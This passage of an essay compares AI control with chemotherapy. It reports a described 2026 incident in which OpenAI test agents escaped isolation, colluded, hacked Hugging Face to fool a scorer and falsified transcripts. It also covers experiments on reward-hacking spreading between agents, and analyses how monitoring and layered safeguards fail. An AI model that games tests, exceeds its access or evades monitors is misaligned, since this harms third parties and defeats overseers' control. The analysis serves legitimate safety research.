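Some oncologists try to delay resistance by giving less treatment. Standard treatment uses the highest dose the patient can tolerate, which kills nearly all the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition for space and nutrients. The alternative, adaptive therapy, stops the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. Resistance often puts cells at a disadvantage when there is no drug, for example because drug pumps use energy, so sensitive cells tend to outgrow resistant ones. When the tumour has grown back, most of its cells are still sensitive and the drug works again.

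Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, a small trial in men with advanced prostate cancer. Abiraterone is a hormone treatment, not chemotherapy, but tumours also become resistant to it. The doctors stopped the drug when a patient's PSA, a blood protein that indicates how much prostate cancer there is, had fallen by more than half. They restarted it when PSA returned to its original level.

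| | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous treatment (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Average share of time without the drug | 46% | None |
| Still alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |

These are large differences, but the trial did not assign patients at random, as the investigators acknowledged in *Response to Mistry*, a reply to a critic of their early results. They drew the comparison group from the records of men who had chosen standard treatment at the same hospital. The two groups were similar in age, PSA and tumour grade, but may have differed in unmeasured ways.

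A randomised trial of a related approach, which interrupted hormone treatment at an earlier stage of prostate cancer, found neither intermittent nor continuous treatment superior. Zhang and colleagues think intermittent treatment showed no advantage because patients first had eight months of continuous treatment, which would have killed almost all the sensitive cells. They also think most of their own patients eventually relapsed because doctors stopped the drug too late in each cycle. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on computer simulations. Adaptive therapy is promising but still needs a larger, randomised trial.

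The analogy gives developers no reason to relax their controls on a deployed model. Sensitive cells hold resistant ones back by competing with them, but nothing in a misaligned model would grow stronger and hold the misalignment back if the controls were lifted, so a scheming AI would just have a better opportunity to act.

The idea has a closer counterpart in training. Open and silent shortcuts compete in a sense, because a model can earn the same reward with either. If developers penalise only the open ones, they give the silent ones an advantage. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google tolerates open shortcuts it could suppress so as not to encourage silent ones, which are worse, much as an oncologist stops a drug early so as not to favour resistant cells.

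This works better if hiding a shortcut makes it harder to use. A model may struggle to work out a shortcut that it has to keep out of its written reasoning, but this difficulty may be shrinking as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. Some models are also very good at controlling what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher on a test of this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not exist yet.

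Oncologists using adaptive therapy have to leave part of the tumour alive to hold back the rest, but AI developers can sometimes redesign a training task so that the shortcut no longer earns a reward, whether the model takes it openly or silently.

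## Can controls fail in ways that chemotherapy does not?

Doctors who give palliative chemotherapy expect it to stop working, and they usually find out in time to respond. They scan the patient every two or three months. When the tumour starts growing again, they can change the drug, or stop treatment and help the patient prepare for death. Someone who thinks of AI control in the same way may expect a similar decline, with incidents slowly becoming more frequent and enough time to respond after each one.

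The main objection to the analogy is that control, unlike chemotherapy, may fail without warning. It could fail undetected or within hours, and for thousands of copies of a model at once. The damage might be irreversible and could affect everyone, whereas chemotherapy affects one patient who agreed to it. An incident in July 2026 can be used to test each part of this objection.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

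OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent was a copy of a model working through one task. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but both kinds of isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of these agents joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

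The agents' main motive seems to have been cheating on the test. Those that began looking for a way to cheat usually had a task that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. Within hours they worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents gained nothing from the attack.

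This was far from scheming, because the agents were aiming for a passing score and showed little sign of a hidden long-term plan. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks and unethical, but they joined it anyway. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In one of the worst cases he found, an agent proposed a malicious software change and described it misleadingly.

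OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unsanctioned messages and internet access |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the affected system, which also happens to wipe the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
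| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that the agents were its own |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that it had caused the break-in.

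### Failures that nobody notices

Cancer can also grow unnoticed while a tumour is too small to show on a scan. But doctors know roughly what they are looking for, and a tumour does not grow any differently when a scan is due.

At OpenAI, the main problem was that people did not recognise the trouble, even when they had seen signs of it. The alert that led the company to investigate came 68 days after the first note. A team had seen some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not grasp what it meant. Similarly, a hospital scan can show a shadow that nobody follows up. Better organisation could have prevented the failure at OpenAI, and the company has admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

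The agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions are more worrying. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and every false entry METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A tumour cannot alter its own scan, whereas developers who judge their controls by records like these would have no reason to respond if the records were wrong.

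In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith gives a deeper reason why failures might go unnoticed. He argues that the central difficulty is "superhuman strategies", meaning plans for gaining power that people could not have thought of themselves, or could not recognise as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out. If people can't think of a plan, they can't block it in advance, but they may still spot it under way, because recognising a bad action is usually easier than listing every possible one. If they can't recognise it either, watching more closely doesn't help, just as a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster sees every move but can't tell which one decided the game.

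The Hugging Face agents were less subtle. They wrote down what they were doing, often in plain words, and investigators reconstructed much of it within weeks. The incident is therefore evidence that people can miss failures they are able to understand, but it isn't evidence about failures they couldn't understand.

Carlsmith thinks people can do a good deal about superhuman strategies, mostly before AI reaches superintelligence. The problem does not arise if people could detect all of an AI's plans, which may be true of some roughly human-level AIs. But an AI that is ordinary in most respects might be superhuman at hacking.

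He also suggests that a team could test each step of a possible escape separately when a full attack on the controls would be too dangerous. That way, no single success would allow an escape.

Developers would need superhuman help to control a superintelligence. Carlsmith hopes this help could come from weaker AIs that developers trust, perhaps many of them working together with people. Relying on untrusted AIs would be much riskier, because they might collude with the AI they were supposed to check. Developers could plant bad outputs and see whether the checking AI reports them, but a superintelligence might find a way to collude that the developers hadn't tested for.

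Carlsmith also proposes making cooperation more attractive to the AI, for example by offering it resources or help with something it wants. This does not depend on foreseeing the AI's plans. But the AI has to believe the offer, and an AI powerful enough to take whatever it wants would have little reason to bargain. Carlsmith is very sceptical of any approach to safety that requires people to close off a superintelligence's options, but he thinks closing some of them is still worthwhile.

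### Failures that are too fast to stop

Even if people recognise a failure, it may be over before they can act. The fastest-growing tumours take about a day to double in size, and most take weeks or months. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. The agents first ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, a Saturday, and had extensive access to several of its systems the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

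Carlsmith separates two problems. Checking every action may take too many resources, and checks may be too slow to stop the bad actions they catch. Suppose that checkers review a random 10% of an AI's actions and recognise every bad one they review. They have about a 0.5% chance of missing every bad action if the AI needs 50 to succeed, and a 59% chance if it needs five. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a long campaign, like the one in July, than a short one. An AI that did all its damage in a few minutes might also finish before anyone read the actions selected for review.

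Checking can be expensive. For this investigation, METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Automated checking can be very fast, though. Hugging Face first detected the break-in with the help of AI, then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. Carlsmith thinks that if developers had AI checkers they could trust, they could deal with cost and delay mostly by spending enough on computing power.

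The attack was fast, but the agents had been finding ways around their isolation since May, so it mainly surprised people who had missed the build-up. A sudden failure, caused by a schemer that had been waiting or a new model far above the capability threshold, would have no such build-up. The July incident gives no evidence of that kind of failure.

### Failures that many copies share

When a tumour becomes resistant to chemotherapy, the resistance stays with that patient, because cancer almost never spreads from one person to another. But whatever gets one copy of an AI model past its controls may work for every other copy.

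Failures that occur together also weaken the usual defence, which is to use several safeguards so that each can catch what the others miss. Suppose that safeguards A and B each fail 10% of the time. Then:

chance that both fail = 10% × chance that B fails when A has failed

If the failures are independent, B still fails only 10% of the time when A has failed, so both fail 1% of the time. If B always fails when A does, both fail 10% of the time, and B adds nothing. Real cases will often fall between these two. The middle column of the table assumes that half of each safeguard's failures come from a weakness they all share, so 5% of attempts get past every safeguard.

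| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half the failures are shared | All fail, if every failure is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

Adding a third safeguard that fails one time in ten cuts the risk to a tenth if the safeguards fail independently, but barely changes it if half of their failures are shared. Safeguards could share a weakness if they all relied on the same records, or if the AI checking a model were a copy of that model. A weakness in a widely used model could affect everyone who relies on it, unlike a mutation that protects a cancer cell against several drugs at once, which puts one patient at risk.

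*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents' failures are independent, in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, and allowed them to stop and report the problem. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

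Part of that gap could arise because agents cheat more on some problems than on others. Another experiment avoids this difficulty because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

| Model | Cheated after seeing none | Cheated after seeing one | Cheated after seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

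A developer who tested these models one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat in a group. The effect varies widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

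Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. One likely explanation is that the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Bacteria, which Vaid does not mention, are a closer medical parallel here than tumours because they can pass resistance genes directly to their neighbours.

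Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share down to 12%. Warnings worked much less well when the record marked a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

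The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Also, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single model. The results are strong evidence that agents can copy each other's rule-breaking, but cheating on a test is much less serious than escaping from a developer's control, and models that cheat may still refuse to escape.

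At Hugging Face, the rule-breaking did become serious. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% soon joined in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns against reading too much into such figures. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to recruit. Vaid's experiments are better evidence that exposure itself changes behaviour, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw. The incident still shows that failures shared by hundreds of agents can happen outside an experiment and do real damage.

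### Failures that people cannot undo

The failure of chemotherapy can be as final for the patient as any failure of AI control, but doctors can learn from it. Most of the patients in the lung cancer trials died, and the results still help doctors treat other people. If an AI killed everyone or took power permanently, nobody could apply the lessons. Developers would have to learn from less serious failures and hope that the worst kind resembled them.

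The July incident was a less serious failure of this kind. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI still had the model that had done most of the damage, so it could lock the model away. It also delayed some of its largest training runs.

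But recovery was not simple. OpenAI's repairs in early July removed the message board, but the agents had a new one almost as soon as the tests resumed. After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents spent several more days working their way into OpenAI's own systems, and had full control of a group of research computers by 19 July. They were pursuing a test score and made little effort to hide from people. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the successful recovery is weak evidence of how an AI that was trying to survive would fare.

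Hugging Face had also never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A cancer patient can refuse a drug after hearing its risks, and a doctor who gave it without asking would be doing serious wrong even if it worked. OpenAI decided how well to isolate its agents, and its mistake harmed another company. Only a few organisations were harmed, so the incident shows the lack of consent much more clearly than the possible scale of harm.

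Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how many people bear it and whether they consent. A patient might sensibly accept a 1% chance that a treatment will kill them if it offers several more years of life. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and no company can ask everyone whether they accept it. AI control therefore has no obvious counterpart to letting the patient decide, unless governments decide on the public's behalf.

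### The case for ordinary security

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a much calmer lesson from such incidents. They think of AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, that may transform society but that people should not treat as a separate species or a superintelligence in the making. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argued that people could keep control of AI without a technical breakthrough.

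Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed parts of this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They also say that security for AI agents is unsolved. But they see the July incident mainly as a security failure, and think known control methods would have prevented it.

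They therefore want more spending on control, which they think would now do more good than extra spending on alignment. Some of the money should go to research on controlling more capable agents, and some to turning existing research into tools that companies can easily use. Companies would also have to reorganise to use these tools, and the law should make companies liable for what their agents do. Liability would partly address the problem of consent, because a company that put others at risk would have to pay for the damage. This works only if someone survives to sue and the company can afford to pay.

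Kapoor and Narayanan also favour defences against specific dangers. They put cyberattacks first, because agents can carry these out on their own, but also mention biological and military risks. Such defences make society more resilient because they limit the damage whichever AI causes it and whatever its aims are. Hugging Face, for example, contained the break-in before it knew which model was responsible or what the agents were trying to do. However, the safety filters on commercial AI models unexpectedly blocked its requests to analyse the attack, so it had to use a model that it could run itself.

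Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the pessimists about several matters of fact, including whether controls can keep up with AI. They are cautiously optimistic that controls can, given enough investment, whereas Shear thinks that developers must lose in the end. The July incident does little to settle this. If OpenAI failed to use methods that would have worked, then a leading company was careless, but we still don't know how long those methods would keep working on better models.

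People also disagree about whether serious failures will come with warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fairly continuous progress. They point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and that the agents were bad at hiding their traces. OpenAI likewise calls the incident a warning shot. This is somewhat encouraging, but if the agents seldom tried to deceive people, their clumsiness is weak evidence about an AI that did try. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, safety researchers expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, which would make such warnings rarer as they became more important.

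They also dispute the assumption that rogue AI poses endless dangers, and would rather identify particular risks and defend against each. This is sensible for today's agents, since hacking is a widely recognized risk. It would not be enough against the superhuman strategies Carlsmith describes, because nobody could identify those in advance. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will build an AI that much more capable than people. If nobody does, ordinary security may keep working much as it does against human attackers.

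Future incidents could help decide between these views. If a company had carefully applied every known control and its agents still escaped, Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism would look much weaker. If models became more capable for several years without a serious escape, that would count in their favour, unless the models were delaying an escape until it was more likely to succeed.

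## Can control measures leave people less safe?

Chemotherapy drugs attack cancer cells, but also healthy cells that divide quickly. Damage to the bone marrow leaves patients short of white blood cells, and they can die of infections that a healthy person would easily recover from. Some of the drugs also cause leukaemia years later in a small share of the people they cure. This is one reason doctors treating Hodgkin lymphoma switched to a drug combination that rarely causes leukaemia.

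AI control has ordinary side effects, such as slower and more expensive models and less effort for alignment research. Some writers make the more serious claim that control could make a catastrophe more likely or more destructive. That harm would be more like the leukaemia that chemotherapy can later cause, though none of these writers draws the comparison.

### Stopping the warning along with the harm

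In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that control may leave people less safe in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, a short post he describes as mostly a guess. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If alignment is failing, he thinks control may prevent the moderately large incidents that would serve as warnings, leaving only incidents too small to change anything and, eventually, a full AI takeover.

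Kulveit argues that it is hard for any single agent to seize power, for example by overthrowing a government. Most of the misaligned AIs that control could stop would therefore have failed anyway, but in public, which might have frightened people into serious action. An attempt that a company's own safeguards stop is a much weaker warning. He expects the company to announce little more than that its safety systems worked as designed, because the full story could put it out of business.

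Greenblatt replied that the concern was real but that he doubted control was harmful overall. People usually find evidence of misbehaviour by looking for it, so it would be surprising if not looking were the best way to alarm the world. He asked Kulveit for examples of incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that carried little enough risk of catastrophe to be worth allowing. His own clearest example was a weak AI that escapes with almost no chance of taking power, but does so much obvious damage that people react far more strongly than they would to a foiled escape. He thought this unlikely, because an AI seeking power would do better to run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company, sabotage research or quietly win people over. Outsiders would see none of this, so without control there might be no evidence.

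Kulveit offered the example of Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot declared its love for a journalist and threatened some users. This unsettled people outside the AI companies, and some of them started calling for the chatbot's freedom, an early sign of how an AI might find human helpers. Kulveit guessed that proper control measures would have prevented all this. Greenblatt answered that almost any effort to manage the chatbot's behaviour would have prevented it, and that Sydney had done little to make society respond.

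Kulveit also thought it mattered who had the evidence. In aviation, he wrote, governments acted only after people had died, even when specialists already knew about the problems. He did not expect an AI company to shut down after catching its own model sabotaging its work. He also preferred that public incidents happen while AIs are fairly unintelligent, because he expected control measures to stop all but the cleverer and stealthier attempts.

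Kulveit and Greenblatt's main factual disagreement is about whether misaligned AIs would cause visible but survivable harm before they could cause a catastrophe. Kulveit expects a smooth range of incidents, from trivial to fatal, and thinks control removes the ones in the middle. Greenblatt does not expect public accidents, especially deadly ones, until it is too late. If Greenblatt is right, control has few useful warnings to remove. They also disagree about how much more strongly the world would react to public harm than to a foiled attempt.

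The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for Kulveit's argument. The damage was moderate and public, and Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods would have prevented it. But monitoring supplied much of the warning. The public learned whose agents were responsible because OpenAI had a security alert and detailed records. Control includes both monitoring a model and blocking its actions, and Kulveit's argument applies mainly to blocking.

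### A higher fall

Control might also make the eventual disaster larger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be irresponsible, because it would let her climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

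Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

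It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because those precautions don't obviously help the danger grow.

AI control fits the third premise well. Controls gain time by raising the capability a model needs to cause trouble, so the model that finally defeats them will be more capable than the one that would have caused trouble without them.

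Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, including the optimists' view that failure is not certain because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people or devices, and that destruction requires hardly any of the precision that near-perfect safety does. Using AI to improve safety would not solve this, they argue, because the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate, and a brief lapse does more damage when AI is more powerful.

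Others accept that failure will come but want to limit the damage. The philosophers doubt that anyone could contain or repair a large enough disaster, but they concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea, since handles would help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall. Many control measures are more like handles than chalk. Restricting which computers a model can reach makes a failure less likely and limits the damage if the model does fail.

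The third reply is that we should consider later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much worse, but you should obviously still save it. The philosophers answer that AI is different because later disasters aren't certain and an early one might help prevent them. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which could bring the final disaster sooner.

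The argument, like Kulveit's, works only if early failures change what developers do. A climber with broken bones stops climbing, but companies may continue developing AI after an accident. If they do, withholding controls means that people suffer the small disaster and then the large one.

The possible damage may also have a limit. In a footnote, the philosophers accept that if it does, their argument applies only below the height at which a fall might be fatal. If the first uncontrolled failure would already kill everyone, controls could only postpone it, which would give people alive now some more time. Palliative chemotherapy is similar, because postponing a patient's death by six weeks does not make it a greater loss.

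The paper has since appeared in the journal Philosophical Studies, but it seems to have attracted few detailed replies. On a forum page with the paper's abstract, one reader objected that the paper assumes its conclusion. Another said it overlooks the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky propose, which is to halt AI development. That is a good objection to the paper's broad title, but it doesn't answer the paper's argument as applied to control, since a halt limits how powerful AI becomes before it fails. A third reader praised the argument and admitted that it counted against their own alignment proposals, but noted that companies are rushing ahead without any promising alignment method. If AI would become almost as powerful without safety measures, withholding them does little to protect people.

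### Would an early disaster help?

Kulveit's argument and the climbing argument both depend on people responding well to a limited disaster. There are several reasons to doubt that they would. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, a forum post, predicts that people would be confused, blame the wrong cause or accept the disaster by default. In its example, an AI kills several thousand intensive-care patients to minimise suffering and cost. News would arrive from one hospital at a time, and different hospitals might blame different causes.

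Even if everyone understood what had happened, companies might not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. That harm cancels out when each decides whether to launch first, so learning that a disaster would be worse than they thought changes little. If each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a warning shot could even speed up the race. In the model, a warning works only if it leads to a change in incentives, such as making developers liable for damage.

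Aviation is a more hopeful example, but its investigators can usually work out why an aircraft crashed. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how these investigations have kept fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. It concludes that people must prepare now to make use of an AI warning shot. According to *The Control Paradox*, most people in the AI community wanted to delay new models and increase control and monitoring after the summer of 2026. If Kulveit is right, more control would make the next warning less likely.

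An example with invented numbers shows how much the public response matters. Suppose early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without control and a 5% chance with it. If people survive that stage, they face a 50% chance of a later catastrophe, or 25% if they responded strongly to an earlier incident. Suppose also that survivors of the early stage have a 30% chance of seeing a moderate incident, and that control turns every such incident into a foiled attempt.

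| Is there control? | Share of incidents or foiled attempts that prompt a strong response | Chance of surviving both stages |
|---|---|---|
| No | One in five | 46.4% |
| No | One in two | 48.4% |
| Yes | None | 47.5% |
| Yes | One in eight | 48.4% |

If half of all public incidents prompted a strong response and foiled attempts never did, control would slightly reduce the chance of survival. But if one foiled attempt in eight prompted such a response, control would do no harm. Kulveit's argument is therefore strongest if companies keep nearly all foiled attempts quiet. Requiring companies to report these attempts in detail, or giving outside investigators access to the records, would answer much of the argument without giving up control measures.

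One commenter told Kulveit that it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit replied that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots, but the commenter had objected to not averting them. Greenblatt asked whether Kulveit would also favour publishing the weights of AIs that could automate whole fields of research, since this would produce even more alarming incidents. Greenblatt thought publishing them would kill many people and make it very hard to slow AI down afterwards.

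Cappelen and Hawthorne developed a related proposal with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*. They imagine a safety measure that saves a small city from an AI in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody stops AI development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident or near-accident into a ban on dangerous research.

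In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred also want a ban, but they doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for such an uncertain benefit. They add that companies could dismiss an accident as a fixable glitch, and that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win. They would rather use public anger about job losses. In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that leveraging an accident doesn't mean causing it, or allowing it in the morally relevant sense. They want more effort put into turning an accident into effective policy. Understood this way, accident leveraging is compatible with control, because developers can prevent an accident and publicise how close it came.

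### Chemotherapy as an argument against licensing

In an October 2023 essay, Lengerich uses the side effects of chemotherapy to argue against broad licensing of AI, which would require developers to get official permission. He does not discuss control. He accepts that chemotherapy might stop a fast-growing, adversarial threat, but it attacks all fast-dividing cells and suppresses the immune system, so the patient can die of an ordinary infection. He argues that licensing would similarly suppress the experiments and investment that society needs to recognise and fight new threats, and that it could give a rogue political group a chance to take over.

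He prefers something like immunotherapy that equips T-cells to find a particular cancer. For the internet, this would mean personal AIs that check content for their users, and better ways to tell which sources people can trust. He also lists weaknesses in his metaphor. Blood carries a drug around the body fairly easily, but regulators would struggle to make a whole economy comply. Nobody had tried broad licensing of general-purpose language technology, so he compares it to an untested drug that makes sense only when death is close and other treatments have failed.

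The medical evidence supports his conclusion less than he suggests. T-cell therapies can also have severe side effects, and patients usually receive chemotherapy just before the engineered cells so that their existing immune cells don't compete with the new ones. The targeted treatment therefore often depends on the blunt one. Something similar might be true of AI if broad restrictions gave people time to build specific defences.

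His objection only partly applies to control. Controls that a company puts on its own models leave other developers free to experiment, and monitoring a particular model is already fairly targeted. But very broad restrictions can hamper defenders. For example, commercial safety filters blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the July attack, although those filters are meant to stop people misusing AI and are not control measures. Controls that made AIs too slow or limited for safety research would hamper defenders in a similar way. This risk is a reason to choose controls carefully, but it doesn't show that controls leave people less safe overall.

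### False confidence among developers

Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years but fails in a fifty-year flood. Because the dam makes people feel safe, they build closer to the river, so the fifty-year flood destroys more houses. The commenter who had raised the ethical problem replied that some houses already stand there, and that Kulveit was refusing to protect them because of mistakes other people might make later.

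Whether confidence in control measures does harm depends on what developers would do without it. Suppose a company will use a model only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%. Without controls, it estimates 10% and leaves the model off. With controls, its tests suggest a risk below 1%, so it uses the model. Redwood thinks the real chance after such a result would be more like 5% to 20%, so the controls have raised the risk from almost nothing to a substantial level. But if the company would have used the model anyway, even imperfect controls could make everyone safer.

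Controls can also give companies a commercial reason to build more powerful AIs. One reader of *The Case Against AI Control Research* suggested that scheming might make early AIs obviously unhelpful for research. If so, finding a way to get useful work out of them would increase the incentive to build smarter ones. Shlegeris thinks developing methods that give companies more usefulness for a given level of safety is still a good bet. This is true if companies use the improvement to increase safety, but they could instead accept the same risk and use more powerful models.

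A good safety record can make people more confident even if the risk hasn't changed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Hot gas had damaged seals on the space shuttle's boosters during earlier flights, but because the shuttle kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. In 1986 a seal failed and seven people died. AI developers could make the same mistake after a series of minor escapes.

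Developers also have little evidence to correct their impressions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the real uses of general-purpose AI, and says developers vary widely in how much they disclose. It suggests using several layers of safeguards, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) warns that each safeguard added after a failure brings its own complexity, which can open new paths to the accidents it was meant to prevent. The same paper distinguishes security from safety. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but laws, training and norms make a society safe from guns. Similarly, a company could secure each of its models and still make the world less safe by building the next one too soon.

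Wentworth most fears this kind of mistake when early AI produces worthless safety research that persuades its developers they can handle a stronger system. Cancer patients make a similar mistake when they believe palliative treatment will cure them, but their false hope does not make the tumour grow, whereas a developer's can lead directly to a more dangerous AI. Companies could reduce this risk by deciding what their controls permit before they see the test results, and by having outsiders judge whether the evidence is good enough.

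### Harm to the AIs

Unlike a tumour, an AI might have interests that people should respect. If so, it could be wrong to confine AIs, watch everything they do and deceive them with staged opportunities to misbehave. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in 2024 to study whether AI models could have moral significance and what might protect them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about AI psychosis* (2025).

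Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks we should not treat models as though they had feelings, rights or any claim to our concern, because the evidence doesn't justify it and because it would make containment and alignment harder. The second reason shows that respecting AIs' interests could have drawbacks, but it isn't evidence about whether they have any interests.

One reply to the moral objection is that people could compensate the AIs. The benefits that Carlsmith proposes offering AIs for cooperating could also make up for some of the harm, and could be given later. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle run them again and give them something they value once it was safe to do so.

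Quarantine is a closer medical parallel to AI control than chemotherapy, though none of these writers uses it. Health authorities sometimes confine people who may not be infectious, and many think the authorities owe those people decent conditions and compensation for lost income. Compensating an AI would be harder because, while people in quarantine can say what they have lost, nobody knows whether an AI has interests or what would satisfy them, and a scheming AI might misreport its wishes to gain power. Compensation also isn't the same as consent, and it could not make up for every kind of suffering.

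The alternatives to control raise moral problems too. Retraining an AI until it wants what its developers want may interfere with it more deeply than restricting it would, and deleting it might be worse still. Not building such AIs would avoid the problem, but once they exist, the threat to billions of people could justify confining them if their conditions were as good as safety allowed.

Better treatment might also make people safer. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AIs would be more likely to seek power in catastrophic ways if developers constantly destroyed, replaced and exploited them. If so, harsh controls could add to the danger they are meant to contain. This argument assumes that the AIs have lasting goals that such treatment frustrates, which is uncertain for present models. Still, the possibility gives developers a practical reason to avoid restrictions that add little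 safety.

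## When should developers stop relying on control?

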